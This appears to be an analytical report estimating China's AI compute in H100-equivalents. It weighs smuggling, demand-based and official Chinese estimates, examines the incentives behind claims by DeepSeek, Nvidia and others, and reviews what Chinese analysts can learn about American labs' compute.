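Some errors would cancel out. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips count as rented if they are in Malaysia serving Chinese tenants, and as smuggled if they are in Shenzhen. An analyst who confuses the two would miscount the chips in China but still get the right total for Chinese firms.

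Using a different smuggling estimate changes the total less than the interval suggests. With Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e, the total in China rises to 2.0 million and the total for Chinese firms to 3.1 million. Grunewald wrote in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, compared with 52% in Zakaria's total.

The newest estimate of smuggling, from Nanos and colleagues in December 2026, puts the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China at more than 1.5 GW. How much computation that represents depends on which chips they are. If all of them were H100s, which use about 1.2 kilowatts each including their share of the rest of the server, 1.5 GW would be 1.2 million H100e. If they had the same ratio of compute to power as Colossus 2, which has newer chips, it would be 1.8 million. Both figures are far above Zakaria's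 median for smuggling, and they would raise the total in China to between 2.6 and 3.1 million H100e. The older estimates stop at the end of 2025, which explains part of the difference.

### Working back from demand

Corvino's estimate has five steps:

1. Serving users takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs 431,000 H100e for this work.
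3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation provides 2,336 hours per chip, so China needs another 128,000 H100e.
4. Together these make a minimum installed base of about 558,000 H100e.
5. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at a given moment, so the full stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2, or 2.8 million.

The first step adds up several kinds of use. The largest is businesses' paid access to models, at about 50,000 H100e. Corvino started from OpenAI's disclosure that around 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that comes to 41,000 H100e. Corvino then guessed the business use of other American companies' models and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% of the American total. Recommendation systems,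 such as the one that chooses videos on Douyin, add 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial systems add 45,000, the figure ChinaTalk is least confident in. The 300 million casual users who send a few short questions a day need only about 1,000.

The last step counts idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as a fraction of all the chips China has bought, including idle ones, so Corvino should have divided only the compute that is running by 20% to get the full stock. Corvino instead divided 558,000 H100e, which includes chips that are idle between requests and training clusters that stand unused for eight months of the year. Training uses about 34,000 H100e when averaged over the year. Adding the chips that are serving users brings the total to 271,000, and dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published result.

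The published result could still be right if the 20% meant the share of China's chips that companies have put into service at all. Four out of five chips would then be in transit, in storage or waiting to be used. Some certainly are, since Chinese companies have been buying quickly and many local data centres have few customers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that use varies widely between AI computing centres, and singled out those built by local governments or state-backed firms. But four in five is hard to believe when developers were paying smugglers for more chips.

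Even without this problem, the choice of 20% would decide the answer. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible.

| Share of all chips working | Published method | Counting idle time once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

With a suitable percentage, the published method would have produced a number close to Zakaria's for almost any total from 1.9 to 5.6 million. The match could therefore be luck, even if nobody deliberately adjusted the percentage. Corvino acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

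Evidence from later in 2026 casts doubt on the first step too. Cunningham estimated that DeepSeek's paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, serving them would take between 156,000 and 520,000 H100e, yet DeepSeek reportedly had about 20,000 chips. Its models activate few parameters per token, and most tokens are probably prompts, which chips process much faster than answers. Corvino's rate may suit a large American model writing long answers, but is far too low for DeepSeek. A higher rate would reduce the number of chips needed for the same use, but use has grown since the estimate, which would increase the number.

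Corvino also projected the stock to the end of 2026 by scaling up only the chips that serve users. If use grew fivefold, as global token consumption has each year, China would need about 11 million H100e. Chinese officials reported less than a quarter of that in September. Rented chips could not plausibly fill the gap, so either use grew more slowly or each chip did more work.

### China's official figures

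The Chinese government publishes a national total for what it calls intelligent computing capacity. The industry ministry announces the figure every few months, and the National Data Administration has published its own. Neither gives a chip count.

The agency did state the number format for its end-of-2025 figure. According to Xinhua's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026), the agency's annual report on digital development gives 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS) in 16-bit arithmetic. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) describes the ministry's figure for June 2025 as 16-bit too. Most AI chips gain about as much speed from 8-bit arithmetic as the H100 does, so dividing these figures by the H100's 16-bit speed gives a fair approximation of H100e.

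| Date | EFLOPS | Source of the figure | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | Industry ministry | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (from the reported growth rate) | Industry ministry | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Industry ministry | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Industry ministry | 2.21 million |
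| June 2026 | 2,400 | Head of a national data institute | 2.43 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | Industry ministry | 2.62 million |

Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports that a vice-minister announced the first figure at a conference. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) attributes the March figure to another vice-minister's press conference. For September 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) quotes the ministry official Xie Cun, who said capacity had grown 146% in a year.

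The two figures for June 2026 differ by about 10%. The higher one is from Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, who said that capacity had risen 50.9% since the end of 2025 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). That increase implies an end-2025 figure of exactly 1,590, which matches the National Data Administration's, so the Administration and the ministry seem to keep separate series. If the Administration's figure was also 10% higher than the ministry's in December, the ministry's would have been about 1,450.

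### Testing the official total

At the end of 2025, the official figure equalled 1.6 million H100e, 12% below Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million for chips in China. The two figures are close, given that Zakaria's is an outsider's estimate that depends partly on assumptions about smuggling, while the official figure is a government statistic.

The two totals did not match six months earlier, in June 2025. Huawei's 2025 output was equivalent to about 550,000 H100e, and Zakaria's median estimate for smuggling that year is 312,000. Subtracting half of each from the 1.8 million leaves about 1.4 million for June, when the official figure was equivalent to only 0.8 million. The official total then grew by 810,000 H100e in the second half of the year, nearly twice what Huawei and smuggling would have supplied.

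Several things could explain the jump. Zakaria counts chips when sellers deliver them, while officials may count them only when a data centre opens, so the official increase for the second half of 2025 could include chips that China bought much earlier. The change from the ministry's figures to the agency's explains about 140 EFLOPS of the jump, if the 10% difference held. Officials may also have begun to include more sites. Tao quotes a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1,037 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 and 2,782 in 2028. The official total had nearly reached the 2028 figure by September 2026.

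The outside evidence for 2026 supports the official series better than the match in December does. From March to September the ministry's total rose by 710 EFLOPS, or 718,000 H100e. Half of Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei's 2026 output is 440,000 H100e, although Huawei probably made more of its chips late in the year. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would add 156,000 by Zakaria's median estimate or 240,000 by Epoch AI's, for a total of 596,000 to 680,000. Other Chinese chipmakers and the first H200s could supply the rest.

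The match could still be a coincidence, because the two totals may not include the same chips. Chinese operators might not report smuggled chips to the government. Zakaria's count falls to under 1.4 million without those chips, and the official figure would then be 18% too high instead of 12% too low. Officials could also be counting gaming cards and chips older than the A100, which Zakaria leaves out. Nvidia also advertises a peak speed twice the ordinary one for calculations in which half of certain numbers are zero. If some operators reported that speed, their capacity would look twice as large.

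The Chinese government doesn't observe all this capacity directly either. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025) reports that a new national platform could monitor 857,000 PFLOPS of computing in December 2025. That is at most 54% of the official total for AI, and officials could assign work to only 96,000 PFLOPS. The rest of the national figure must come from other sources, perhaps reports from operators and local governments, whose quality outsiders can't judge.

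The ministry also reported that computing facilities nationwide had an overall utilisation of 71.4% in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). This is probably the share of racks in use, like the 76% that Epoch AI applied to Horinger, so it need not contradict Corvino's 20%. If 71.4% of AI chips had been busy, Corvino's 271,000 H100e of running compute would imply a stock of only about 380,000 H100e, less than China's lawful imports alone.

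### Matching Epoch AI's shares

Epoch AI has published two widely quoted estimates of China's share of AI compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). In October 2026, Epoch AI used import data to estimate that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 was located in China.

The first share covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and leaves out smuggled ones. It corresponds to a little over 1 million H100e out of a world total of about 20 million. Zakaria's figures for lawful imports and Huawei add up to 1.16 million, but they come largely from Epoch AI, so the two estimates aren't independent.

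Including the missing chips closes most of the gap between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is about 3% of the world total, and Zakaria's count for the other Chinese makers is about 1%. Adding both brings China's share to between 9% and 10%. This calculation works only if customs records captured most of the smuggled chips, perhaps under false descriptions, and Epoch AI has not shown that they did.

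Epoch AI's smuggling report implies a similar number, about 2 million H100e, since it puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's total.

Turning a share into a quantity also requires a world total for the right date. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Ten per cent of the total was 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, but at that growth rate it would have been 3.6 million six months later. Because the world total is growing so fast, China's share can fall even while its stock grows quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, but Huawei alone may add almost half the combined compute of all the chips Zakaria found in China.

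Shares based on known clusters are harder to interpret. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put China's share at 15% and the United States' at about 75% in 2025, based on a dataset of 500 systems. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) use Epoch AI's cluster data but treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound, and they leave China out of their chart of planned clusters for lack of information. The 15% could still be too high if the dataset misses a larger fraction of American compute than of Chinese compute.

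| Estimate | Date | What it includes | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership | End of 2025 | Lawful Nvidia and AMD chips; Huawei | Just over 1 million |
| ChinaTalk, without smuggling | About end of 2025 | Lawful imports and all Chinese makers | 1.4 million |
| National Data Administration | End of 2025 | AI computing in China | 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, in China | About end of 2025 | Lawful, Chinese-made and smuggled | 1.8 million |
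| Epoch AI, from its smuggling report | End of 2025 | China's total, including smuggled chips | About 2 million |
| ChinaTalk, supply | About end of 2025 | All of the above and rented chips | 2.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, demand as published | Early 2026 | All chips behind Chinese AI use | 2.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, demand with idle time counted once | Early 2026 | The same | 1.4 million |
| Industry ministry | September 2026 | AI computing in China | 2.6 million |

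The official figure for chips inside China at the end of 2025 and the estimates that include smuggling all fall between 1.6 and 2.0 million H100e. That range is narrow, but only the official figure is independent of Epoch AI's data, so a true value of 1.2 or 3 million would not be very surprising. Zakaria's is the only real count of all the compute Chinese firms can use, and more than a third of that total is rented.

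### The total and the largest training run

Running for 90 days at 35% utilisation, 2.8 million H100e could in principle perform about 7.5 × 10^27 operations, more than 300 times the estimate for Kimi K3's pre-training. Unemployment Labs' best estimate is that Moonshot trained K3 on 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells, equal to at most 0.3% of that stock.

Rival companies own the rest, and much of it is being used to serve users or is unsuitable for training. If DeepSeek's reported 20,000 chips were all H100s and were used for nothing else, they could do only about 5.4 × 10^25 operations in the same 90 days. That would be about two and a half times the compute used to pre-train K3, regardless of whether the national total is 1.8 million or 4.8 million.

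The size of the largest clusters is a better guide, though the public numbers are crude. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026), up from 42 at the end of 2025. Ten thousand H20s equal 1,500 H100e and 10,000 Blackwells equal 25,000, so two sites in this category could differ greatly in what they can train. In the United States, Colossus 2 alone has about 1.5 million H100e, four-fifths of Zakaria's count for all of China.

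Most of China's future computing capacity may be used for inference rather than training. Xinhua quotes a forecast from Liu Wenqiang, of the China Center for Information Industry Development, that intelligent computing will approach 10,000 EFLOPS by 2030, with 85% of it for inference. The remaining 15% for training would be about 1,500 EFLOPS, slightly less than the country's official total at the end of 2025, and Chinese developers would have to share it.

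## Who gains from overstating or understating Chinese compute

Many of the figures behind these totals come from people who benefit if others believe them. Knowing who benefits helps an analyst decide which figures to check first, but it doesn't show which ones are false, because accurate figures often benefit their sources too.

### Chinese companies and governments

Chinese AI developers have several reasons to understate how many chips they have. A small number makes their engineering look more impressive and draws less attention to restricted hardware. It also supports requests for money or for more of Huawei's chips. In 2024, when DeepSeek was not raising money, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the journalist Lily Yu that money had never been the company's problem and that bans on chip shipments were. In the leaked 2026 transcript, Liang tells investors that even all their money would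 not buy enough compute. Each statement fit DeepSeek's situation at the time, but training a leading model had also become much more expensive between the two.

A developer sometimes gains from claiming more compute, for example when recruiting. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of GPUs with no limits on use. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also contradicted the story of Chinese efficiency when he estimated that the best Chinese developers might need four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result.

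When a developer doesn't name its chips, the reason is often unclear, so the omission is weak evidence of smuggled hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform and found that Zhipu was the only notable developer to disclose training on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek's model cards and technical reports don't mention its widely reported Ascend training, although Beijing would probably have welcomed the disclosure.

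Huawei and local governments are more likely to overstate Chinese compute, because Huawei wants to sell chips and local officials want to attract investment. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but Cunningham points out that Huawei did not specify which stage. V4's weights were later found to match Nvidia's Blackwell. Both accounts can be true if DeepSeek pre-trained the model on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's for later work. Huawei has also claimed 70% fewer daily training failures and 1.5 times better utilisation, but gave no starting figures, so the utilisation claim could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 30% to 45%.

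Local governments backed a building boom that left many data centres mostly idle, so their announced capacity is a poor guide to the number of chips in use. The official national total was 12% below ChinaTalk's estimate at the end of 2025, even though Beijing might be expected to inflate it. Cunningham found Meituan's account of training LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese chips technically feasible and internally consistent, although the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

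### Interests in the United States

Nvidia loses sales when export rules tighten, so it benefits if officials believe that smuggling is rare, or that China has good chips of its own and the rules achieve little. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia argued in its licence applications that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. C4ADS traced 56 restricted chips to Chinese institutions, most of them tied to the government and defence industry. This is evidence that the institutions want the chips, but it doesn't show that they depend on them.

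Huawei's strength is easy to present either way, because its expected output for 2026 is tiny beside Nvidia's but large beside China's existing stock.

American AI developers benefit when attention falls on their Chinese rivals' dependence on American technology. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Outsiders can't easily check those numbers. Even if they are right, they concern the copying of a model's answers and don't show how many chips the three companies have.

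The likely direction of bias is less obvious for supporters of export controls, because reports of heavy smuggling help them argue for more enforcement but also help opponents argue that the controls don't work. Grunewald and Fist's first forecast of smuggling in 2024 was less than a tenth of their later estimate, so it was probably much too low.

Officials have a similar interest in enforcement, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has asked to nearly double its budget. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told lawmakers in 2025 that smuggling was "a fact", and a guilty plea in the Super Micro case later supported this. DeepSeek's released weights likewise supported what an official told Reuters about the company's Blackwell chips. The department's estimate that Huawei would make only 200,000 chips in 2025, which made the controls look effective, has proved less accurate, at least as a count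 of all the chips Huawei finished. But the same administration approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, so its officials don't all gain from the same claims about Chinese compute.

Research firms that sell their analysis benefit from striking numbers, which attract subscribers. The best-known example is SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's chip stock. These firms also risk losing customers if their numbers prove wrong.

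### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips and its 50,000

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A month later, SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. These figures are compatible, since a company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* presented the larger number as if it undermined DeepSeek's account.

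The larger number had circulated before. An introduction to the English translation of Yu's interview gave it as the best guess of SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel. The introduction called it "orders of magnitude" more computing power than the 10,000 A100s DeepSeek acknowledged, though it is five times as many chips.

SemiAnalysis warned that 50,000 Hoppers were not the same as 50,000 H100s. It believed DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many H20s on order. If the other 30,000 were H20s, the whole fleet would be equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. DeepSeek also shared the chips with the hedge fund that created it, High-Flyer, which used some for trading.

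| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | High-Flyer | Chips the fund bought in 2021, before the export rules |
| 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek's V3 report | The cluster for V3's official training |
| About 50,000 Hoppers | SemiAnalysis, January 2025 | Chips available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer, apparently including H20 orders |
| About 20,000 H-series | Leaked transcript, 2026 | DeepSeek's chips, most of them newly delivered |

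In May 2025, DeepSeek's engineers wrote in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that V3's network could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but that they had deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". The 16,384 figure follows from the size of the network switches, so it isn't evidence that DeepSeek planned to buy that many chips. The explanation doesn't fit easily with SemiAnalysis's estimate, because a company with 10,000 H800s could have connected more of them. Perhaps High-Flyer was using the rest, or they were at other sites.

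The same paper describes how the engineers adapted V3 to the H800's slow links. For example, they sent each token to sub-networks on at most four servers, because data moved about four times as fast within a server as between servers. This is only weak evidence that the chips were H800s, because the restriction would have been at least as useful with H100s, which move data within a server more than twice as fast as H800s do.

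The leaked transcript casts more doubt on SemiAnalysis's estimate. If most of DeepSeek's 20,000 chips had arrived in the previous two months, the company had fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026, less than half the number of H100s and H800s that SemiAnalysis estimated it had in January 2025. SemiAnalysis's estimate may have been too high, or Liang may have left out High-Flyer's chips. Liang was also asking for money at the time, and nobody has confirmed the transcript.

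DeepSeek reportedly spent about 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $175 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025, which also suggests a smaller fleet. At Epoch AI's estimated price, that would buy about 14,000 H20s, while 30,000 would have cost about $366 million. DeepSeek couldn't have bought all 30,000 in 2025 on that budget, but it could have bought most of them in 2024, or High-Flyer could have paid for them.

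The figure of 2,048 GPUs is therefore credible for V3's final run. No later disclosure has supported the estimate of 50,000, which was never an estimate of V3's training cluster.

### Nvidia's change of position

In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Quartz. He argued that the systems weighed nearly two tons and were easy to track. This may be true of a full rack, but smugglers could choose smaller machines. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* reports that DeepSeek's alleged suppliers used eight-chip servers.

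Nvidia had reason for concern about Megaspeed from 2024, when CEO Jensen Huang learned that the US government was investigating the company, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips. Yet in December 2025, six months after cutting off Megaspeed, Nvidia dismissed reports of smuggled Blackwells as far-fetched, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. Huang declined to testify at a public hearing in June 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026).

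On 3 December 2026, Huang told the committee under oath, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR reports that this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged smuggling into China.

Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). When Warren pressed the point, Huang defended the earlier denials, saying "It was not a lie" and "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." His admission therefore covers smuggling in general but does not explain Megaspeed's missing chips.

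Huang's change of position also adds little to the evidence on how much was smuggled. A defendant in the Super Micro case had pleaded guilty two months earlier, so denying all smuggling had become very hard. The change does show that "no evidence" was a weak assurance from a company that would lose sales by finding some, even if Huang sincerely believed it.

### Checks that work whatever the motive

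An analyst can check whether the numbers in a claim are consistent with each other, as DeepSeek's are for V3 and Meituan's are for LongCat-2.0, but a careful liar can also produce consistent numbers.

A statement that harms the speaker deserves more trust than one that helps. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek said it planned to close a gap in the model's knowledge by using more compute for pre-training, according to Tom's Hardware. That weakens the claim that clever engineering makes chips unnecessary. Liang's reported remark about acquiring "noncompliant chips" is stronger evidence, because it could expose the company's suppliers to prosecution. The analyst still has to consider the audience, because an admission of scarcity that seems likely to hurt a company with customers may be what its founder wants investors to hear.

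Nvidia's executives can face lawsuits or prosecution over false revenue figures, while no comparable penalty deters a developer from misreporting GPU-hours in a technical report. Revenue is therefore a better basis for a count than a remark at a conference. But liability discourages false statements more than omissions, and lawyers can word a statement so that it is hard to disprove. Mollman reports that Huang's opening statement expressed a belief that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That could be true even if many of Nvidia's customers were diverting chips.

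The strongest check on a claim about compute is physical evidence that the person making the claim doesn't control. Unemployment Labs found no conflict between the weights it tested and what developers had disclosed, which suggests that developers who don't want to reveal their chips usually stay silent instead of naming the wrong ones. But H800s and H100s leave the same trace, so the method would miss a Chinese company that trained on H100s and claimed to have used H800s, the lie it had most reason to tell in 2024.

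### ChinaTalk's 1.5-fold correction

In ChinaTalk's estimate of demand, Corvino multiplied DeepSeek's disclosed GPU-hours for V3 by 1.5 to allow for underreporting. ChinaTalk adds experiments and failed runs separately, so the extra 50% has to represent official training hours that DeepSeek used but did not report.

Nobody has published evidence of such hours. The consistency test does not rule them out, but Epoch AI already considers the disclosed figure rather high for a model of V3's design. Corvino's argument about incentives would justify using 1.5 as the top of a range that starts at 1, but not as a central estimate, because it is based on a motive rather than a measurement.

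Removing the correction would lower ChinaTalk's annual training total from 298 million H100e-hours to no less than 199 million, and the number of chips needed for training from 128,000 to about 85,000 H100e. The national total would fall only slightly, from 2.8 million to about 2.6 million. The experiments that DeepSeek openly leaves out could matter far more. If Cunningham's rough estimate of their share is right, counting them would raise the disclosed figure at least fivefold, even if every hour in DeepSeek's report is accurate.

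## What China can see of US training and compute

A Chinese analyst can find out a lot about who owns America's AI chips and where they are, but much less about what the leading labs train on them.

### What American companies publish

Most American AI chips belong to a few large listed companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, nearly three times what ChinaTalk counts in all of China. American securities law requires these companies to publish their capital spending and lease commitments, and anyone in China can read the filings.

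Suppliers' filings can also reveal something about customers they don't name. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the accounts of CoreWeave, a cloud company, to put an upper bound on how much compute Meta was renting from it in early 2026. Two customers accounted for 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's $2 billion revenue that quarter, and no other customer reached 10%. Epoch AI is almost certain that the two were Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta therefore paid at most $200 million, about a third of the full quarterly rate under its contract.

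Companies volunteer some figures too. Amazon said it had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Google's parent company said that about half of its machine-learning compute served cloud customers in 2025.

American data centres are also easier to find than Chinese ones. Besides air permits, analysts can use utility filings, which often show how much power a site has requested. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial satellite images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and older images are free. A Chinese analyst may not need to buy any, because Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* provides images of each site it covers, along with the site's power, estimated compute, operator and construction timeline.

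### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only leading American developer to have disclosed its total computing capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI reported its capacity in terms of electrical power, with 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI filled each year's new capacity with the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling a few months earlier. This is reasonable because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years. By the end of 2025, that mix was about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell. Including a share of the server and other computing equipment, a Hopper uses about 1.45 kilowatts and a Blackwell about 2.09. A Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100e, so the compute per kilowatt is:

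(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 1.45 + 2.09) ≈ 0.945 H100e

That is 945 H100e per megawatt. The 0.2 GW from 2023 included many older chips, and Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 103,000 H100e. The 1.7 GW added since then would provide another 1.61 million, for a total of about 1.71 million. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The main risk is that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other power that doesn't reach the computers. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance. If they do, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e.

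OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, provides a check on the estimate from power. At the rental prices of the time, it implies 1.64 million H100e, which is 6% lower. The two estimates are further apart for the end of 2024, when spending implies about a third more compute than power does.

Estimates for the other leading developers rest on weaker evidence:

| Developer, end of 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
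|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The figure for Anthropic starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. This is a competitor's estimate, and it fits poorly with reported spending. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

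The total number of AI chips Google and Meta have is fairly well known, but how each company divides them up internally is harder to determine. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used between a third and two-thirds of Google's working AI chips, but says this estimate involves a lot of guesswork.

### What American labs keep secret

OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute or dataset in its 2023 technical report. Leading American labs still don't publish the parameter counts, token counts or GPU-hours of their main models. They also keep the weights private, so outsiders can't count the parameters or look for traces of the chips used in training. The labs have stronger models that they haven't released, so outsiders can't test them.

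Some US companies are more open. Meta disclosed that it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s in 2024, and Nvidia has published the weights of its Nemotron models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese labs, by contrast, publish their models' weights and source code. But they say little about their data centres.

It is hard to estimate the compute used in a single training run from the size of an American lab's fleet. OpenAI used about half of its compute, or roughly 870,000 H100e, for research and training in 2025. Running for 90 days at 35% utilisation, those chips could perform about 2.3 × 10^27 operations. A single training run probably used far less, because Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs.

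A Chinese analyst could instead start from Liang Wenfeng's reported figure of 800 billion active parameters for the largest American models. The resulting estimate of 1.7 × 10^26 operations is about a fourteenth of the limit calculated from the chips, but it depends on guesses about the number of parameters and training tokens. A model's price and speed give clues to its active parameters, but they also depend on the developer's profit margin, its chips and how many users it serves at once.

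Chinese sources tend to use unconfirmed numbers when US labs don't publish their own. *美国人工智能产业现状分析报告* (彭, 2026), a report from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, states that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure that has circulated for years but that OpenAI has never confirmed. *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* (巨潮WAVE, 2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, gives equally unsupported figures for the parameters, training tokens and cost of Anthropic's Mythos.

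The same article claims that Meta alone has more GPU computing power than all Chinese AI companies combined. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is more than ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips in China but less than its 2.8 million for all the chips Chinese firms can use, so the claim is plausible only if it leaves out rented compute.

### Chinese estimates of American compute

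The most specific Chinese figures come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026) says that xAI had installed 230,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus site and planned 550,000 Blackwells for the first phase of Colossus 2. At 2.5 H100e each, the 550,000 would equal about 1.38 million H100e, within 7% of Epoch AI's current estimate for the site. Elon Musk had posted both chip counts on X in July 2025, so the close match doesn't show that CAICT has its own sources.

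CAICT also equates OpenAI's planned 10 GW of data centres with 4 to 5 million chips. That works out to 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, which fits Epoch AI's figure for Blackwell.

CAICT's forecast is less convincing. CAICT expects the power of the world's leading clusters to grow about 4.2-fold a year for three years. Starting from 1 GW, that growth would produce a 74 GW cluster, which would use about a seventh as much electricity as the whole United States does now. Even the low end of its 90% interval, 3.1-fold a year, implies 30 GW.

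CAICT credits Epoch AI as a source for its charts of cluster power and training data. CAICT says the training data of models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini is approaching 10^15, but doesn't give a unit. If it means tokens, that would be nearly 30 times what Meituan used for LongCat-2.0, and the American companies have published nothing to support the figure.

Other Chinese institutions compare the countries by scores instead of chips:

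| Index | US score | Chinese score | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspur's computing index for 2022 | 82 | 71 | 87% |
| State institute's AI innovation index for 2025 | 78.44 | 60.49 | 77% |

The older scores are from *2022-2023全球计算力指数评估报告* (2023), published by the server maker Inspur. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China produced the newer ones with Peking University, as reported by 刘 (2026) in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*. The newer index combines 41 indicators, many of them unrelated to compute. Neither percentage is close to the ratio of the two countries' chips. China has about 14% as much AI compute as the United States, based on Epoch AI's import-based shares of 10% for China and 72% for the United States.

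The state institute acknowledges that the United States is far ahead in the size and growth of AI clusters, and one of its directors said China's stock of AI compute was still smaller than America's. Xinhua reports that China's official compute total ranks second in the world, but gives no American figure for comparison.

The institute also claims that leading Chinese models are on average 30.4% more compute-efficient than American ones. According to 刘, the institute divides a model's score on an intelligence index by its training compute. For most leading American models, it would have to estimate that compute, because the developers keep it secret. The 30.4% gap is also surprisingly small. If an American model took ten times as much compute as a Chinese one and scored 20% higher, the Chinese model would be more than eight times as efficient by this measure. The institute may have used the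 logarithm of compute, or compared models of similar size.

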